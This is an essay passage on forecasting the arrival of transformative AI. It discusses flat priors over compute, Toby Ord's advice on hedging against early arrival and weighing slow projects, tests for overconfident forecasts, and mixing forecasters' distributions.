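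The prior may give too much probability to early arrival. If effective compute grows quickly, it gives a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives in the four years to 2030. Ord, who has looked at the evidence, puts the chance at about 20% over five years.

Davidson's remedy works for compute as well as for years. A forecaster who is sure that one more order of magnitude won't be enough can subtract its 4 percentage points from the 76. The two orders after it then hold 8 of the remaining 72, so the chance that the next three orders will be enough falls from 16% to 11%. It was easy to be that sure in 2021, but it is harder now that the evidence is mixed, and a forecaster who rules out the next order should be able to name the missing ability that justifies it.

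### Planning with a wide distribution

Ord's case for a broad distribution is mostly about how to act on it. He warns against two mistakes he thinks policymakers often make. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. It probably won't until the events have begun, and by then only crude responses will be left.

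Planning for the single most likely period is also a mistake. Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance that AI at the level of top human experts arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term would be unprepared about two times in three. Forecasters who publish one date risk losing credibility when it passes, even if they thought it less than 50% likely.

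Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI by putting more effort into that case than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do too much, and may be neglecting projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field or rising to a senior position in government. One such long-term project is the charity Giving What We Can, which Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009 and which more than 10,000 people had joined 17 years later.

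Slow projects lose less of their expected value to the chance of early transformative AI than people assume. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and if the chance of transformative AI in that time is 1 in 5, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time even after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. Ord also sees a reason to act now, because work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected today than it will be later.

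How much the forecast matters depends on how much better the slow project is than the quick alternative. Suppose the slow project takes five years and is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. If effective compute grows by five orders of magnitude in that time, the flat prior gives about a 30% chance of this, and updating with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to 55%. A slow project that is twice as valuable as the quick one if finished in time has 1.4 times its expected value on the flat prior, but only 0.9 times after the update. One that is three times as valuable is the better choice under both forecasts. A planner needs to resolve the disagreement about the likelihood ratio only when it changes which project is better.

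Longer waits also change what is worth doing. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will be two presidential terms further on, other companies may lead the field, and China may have a strong chip industry of its own. Ord concludes that people who take this possibility seriously should be less attached to plans that depend on today's leaders and companies, and should spend less time on daily AI news.

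### Checking for overconfidence

The flat prior remains useful after better evidence arrives because it shows how much evidence a confident forecast requires. Its odds that three more orders of magnitude will be enough are 12 to 64, or about 0.19 to 1. Someone who is 90% sure they will be enough has odds of 9 to 1, so their evidence must be about 48 times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Someone who gives the same event a 1% chance needs evidence about 19 times as likely if it is false as if it is true.

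Both forecasters may have such evidence, but they should be able to say what it is. METR's task lengths and the proofs of 2026 don't seem to support a ratio of 48, because the two have so much in common. Models' weak judgement doesn't seem to support a ratio of 19 in the other direction, because their other weaknesses have disappeared so quickly.

Starting from the same prior each time also lets forecasters at least see which arguments changed their estimates. This helps because estimates can depend on whom a forecaster has been talking to. Abram admitted that his median timeline was decades when he had been talking to people like Tsvi, and less than ten years when he had been talking to people like Kokotajlo.

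### One component of a mixture

A forecaster can also use the prior as one part of a mixture, dividing their belief between several models. Suppose they give half their weight to the flat prior, which assigns 16% to the next three orders of magnitude, and half to a model based on current capabilities, which assigns 60%. The mixture assigns 38%. If developers cross those three orders without success, the flat prior's weight rises from 50% to 68%, because it assigned 84% to this outcome and the capability model assigned only 40%. The mixture then gives more probability to distant requirements, and the forecaster doesn't have to invent a new model after the old one has failed.

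The second component can matter more than the first. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil gave a 50% chance that compute-based models like Davidson's captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra's median of 13 years. If they didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. His overall median was 40 years. If the compute-based half had given an 85% chance of arrival within 40 years, it would have contributed about 42 of the 50 percentage points that make up the median, leaving only 8 for the other half.

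Erdil added that a distribution over arrival dates can't simply be "more uncertain", because the forecaster still has to pick a typical timescale. He chose one that suits a technology we think is possible but have no concrete plan for building. A forecaster who adds a flat prior over compute to a mixture makes the same kind of choice by setting its upper end at 10^41 FLOP. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to simply mix the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which overlap considerably despite their different medians. That mixture and the flat prior are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, because the mixture's timescales come from people who have studied the question and the flat prior's upper end is based on evolution.
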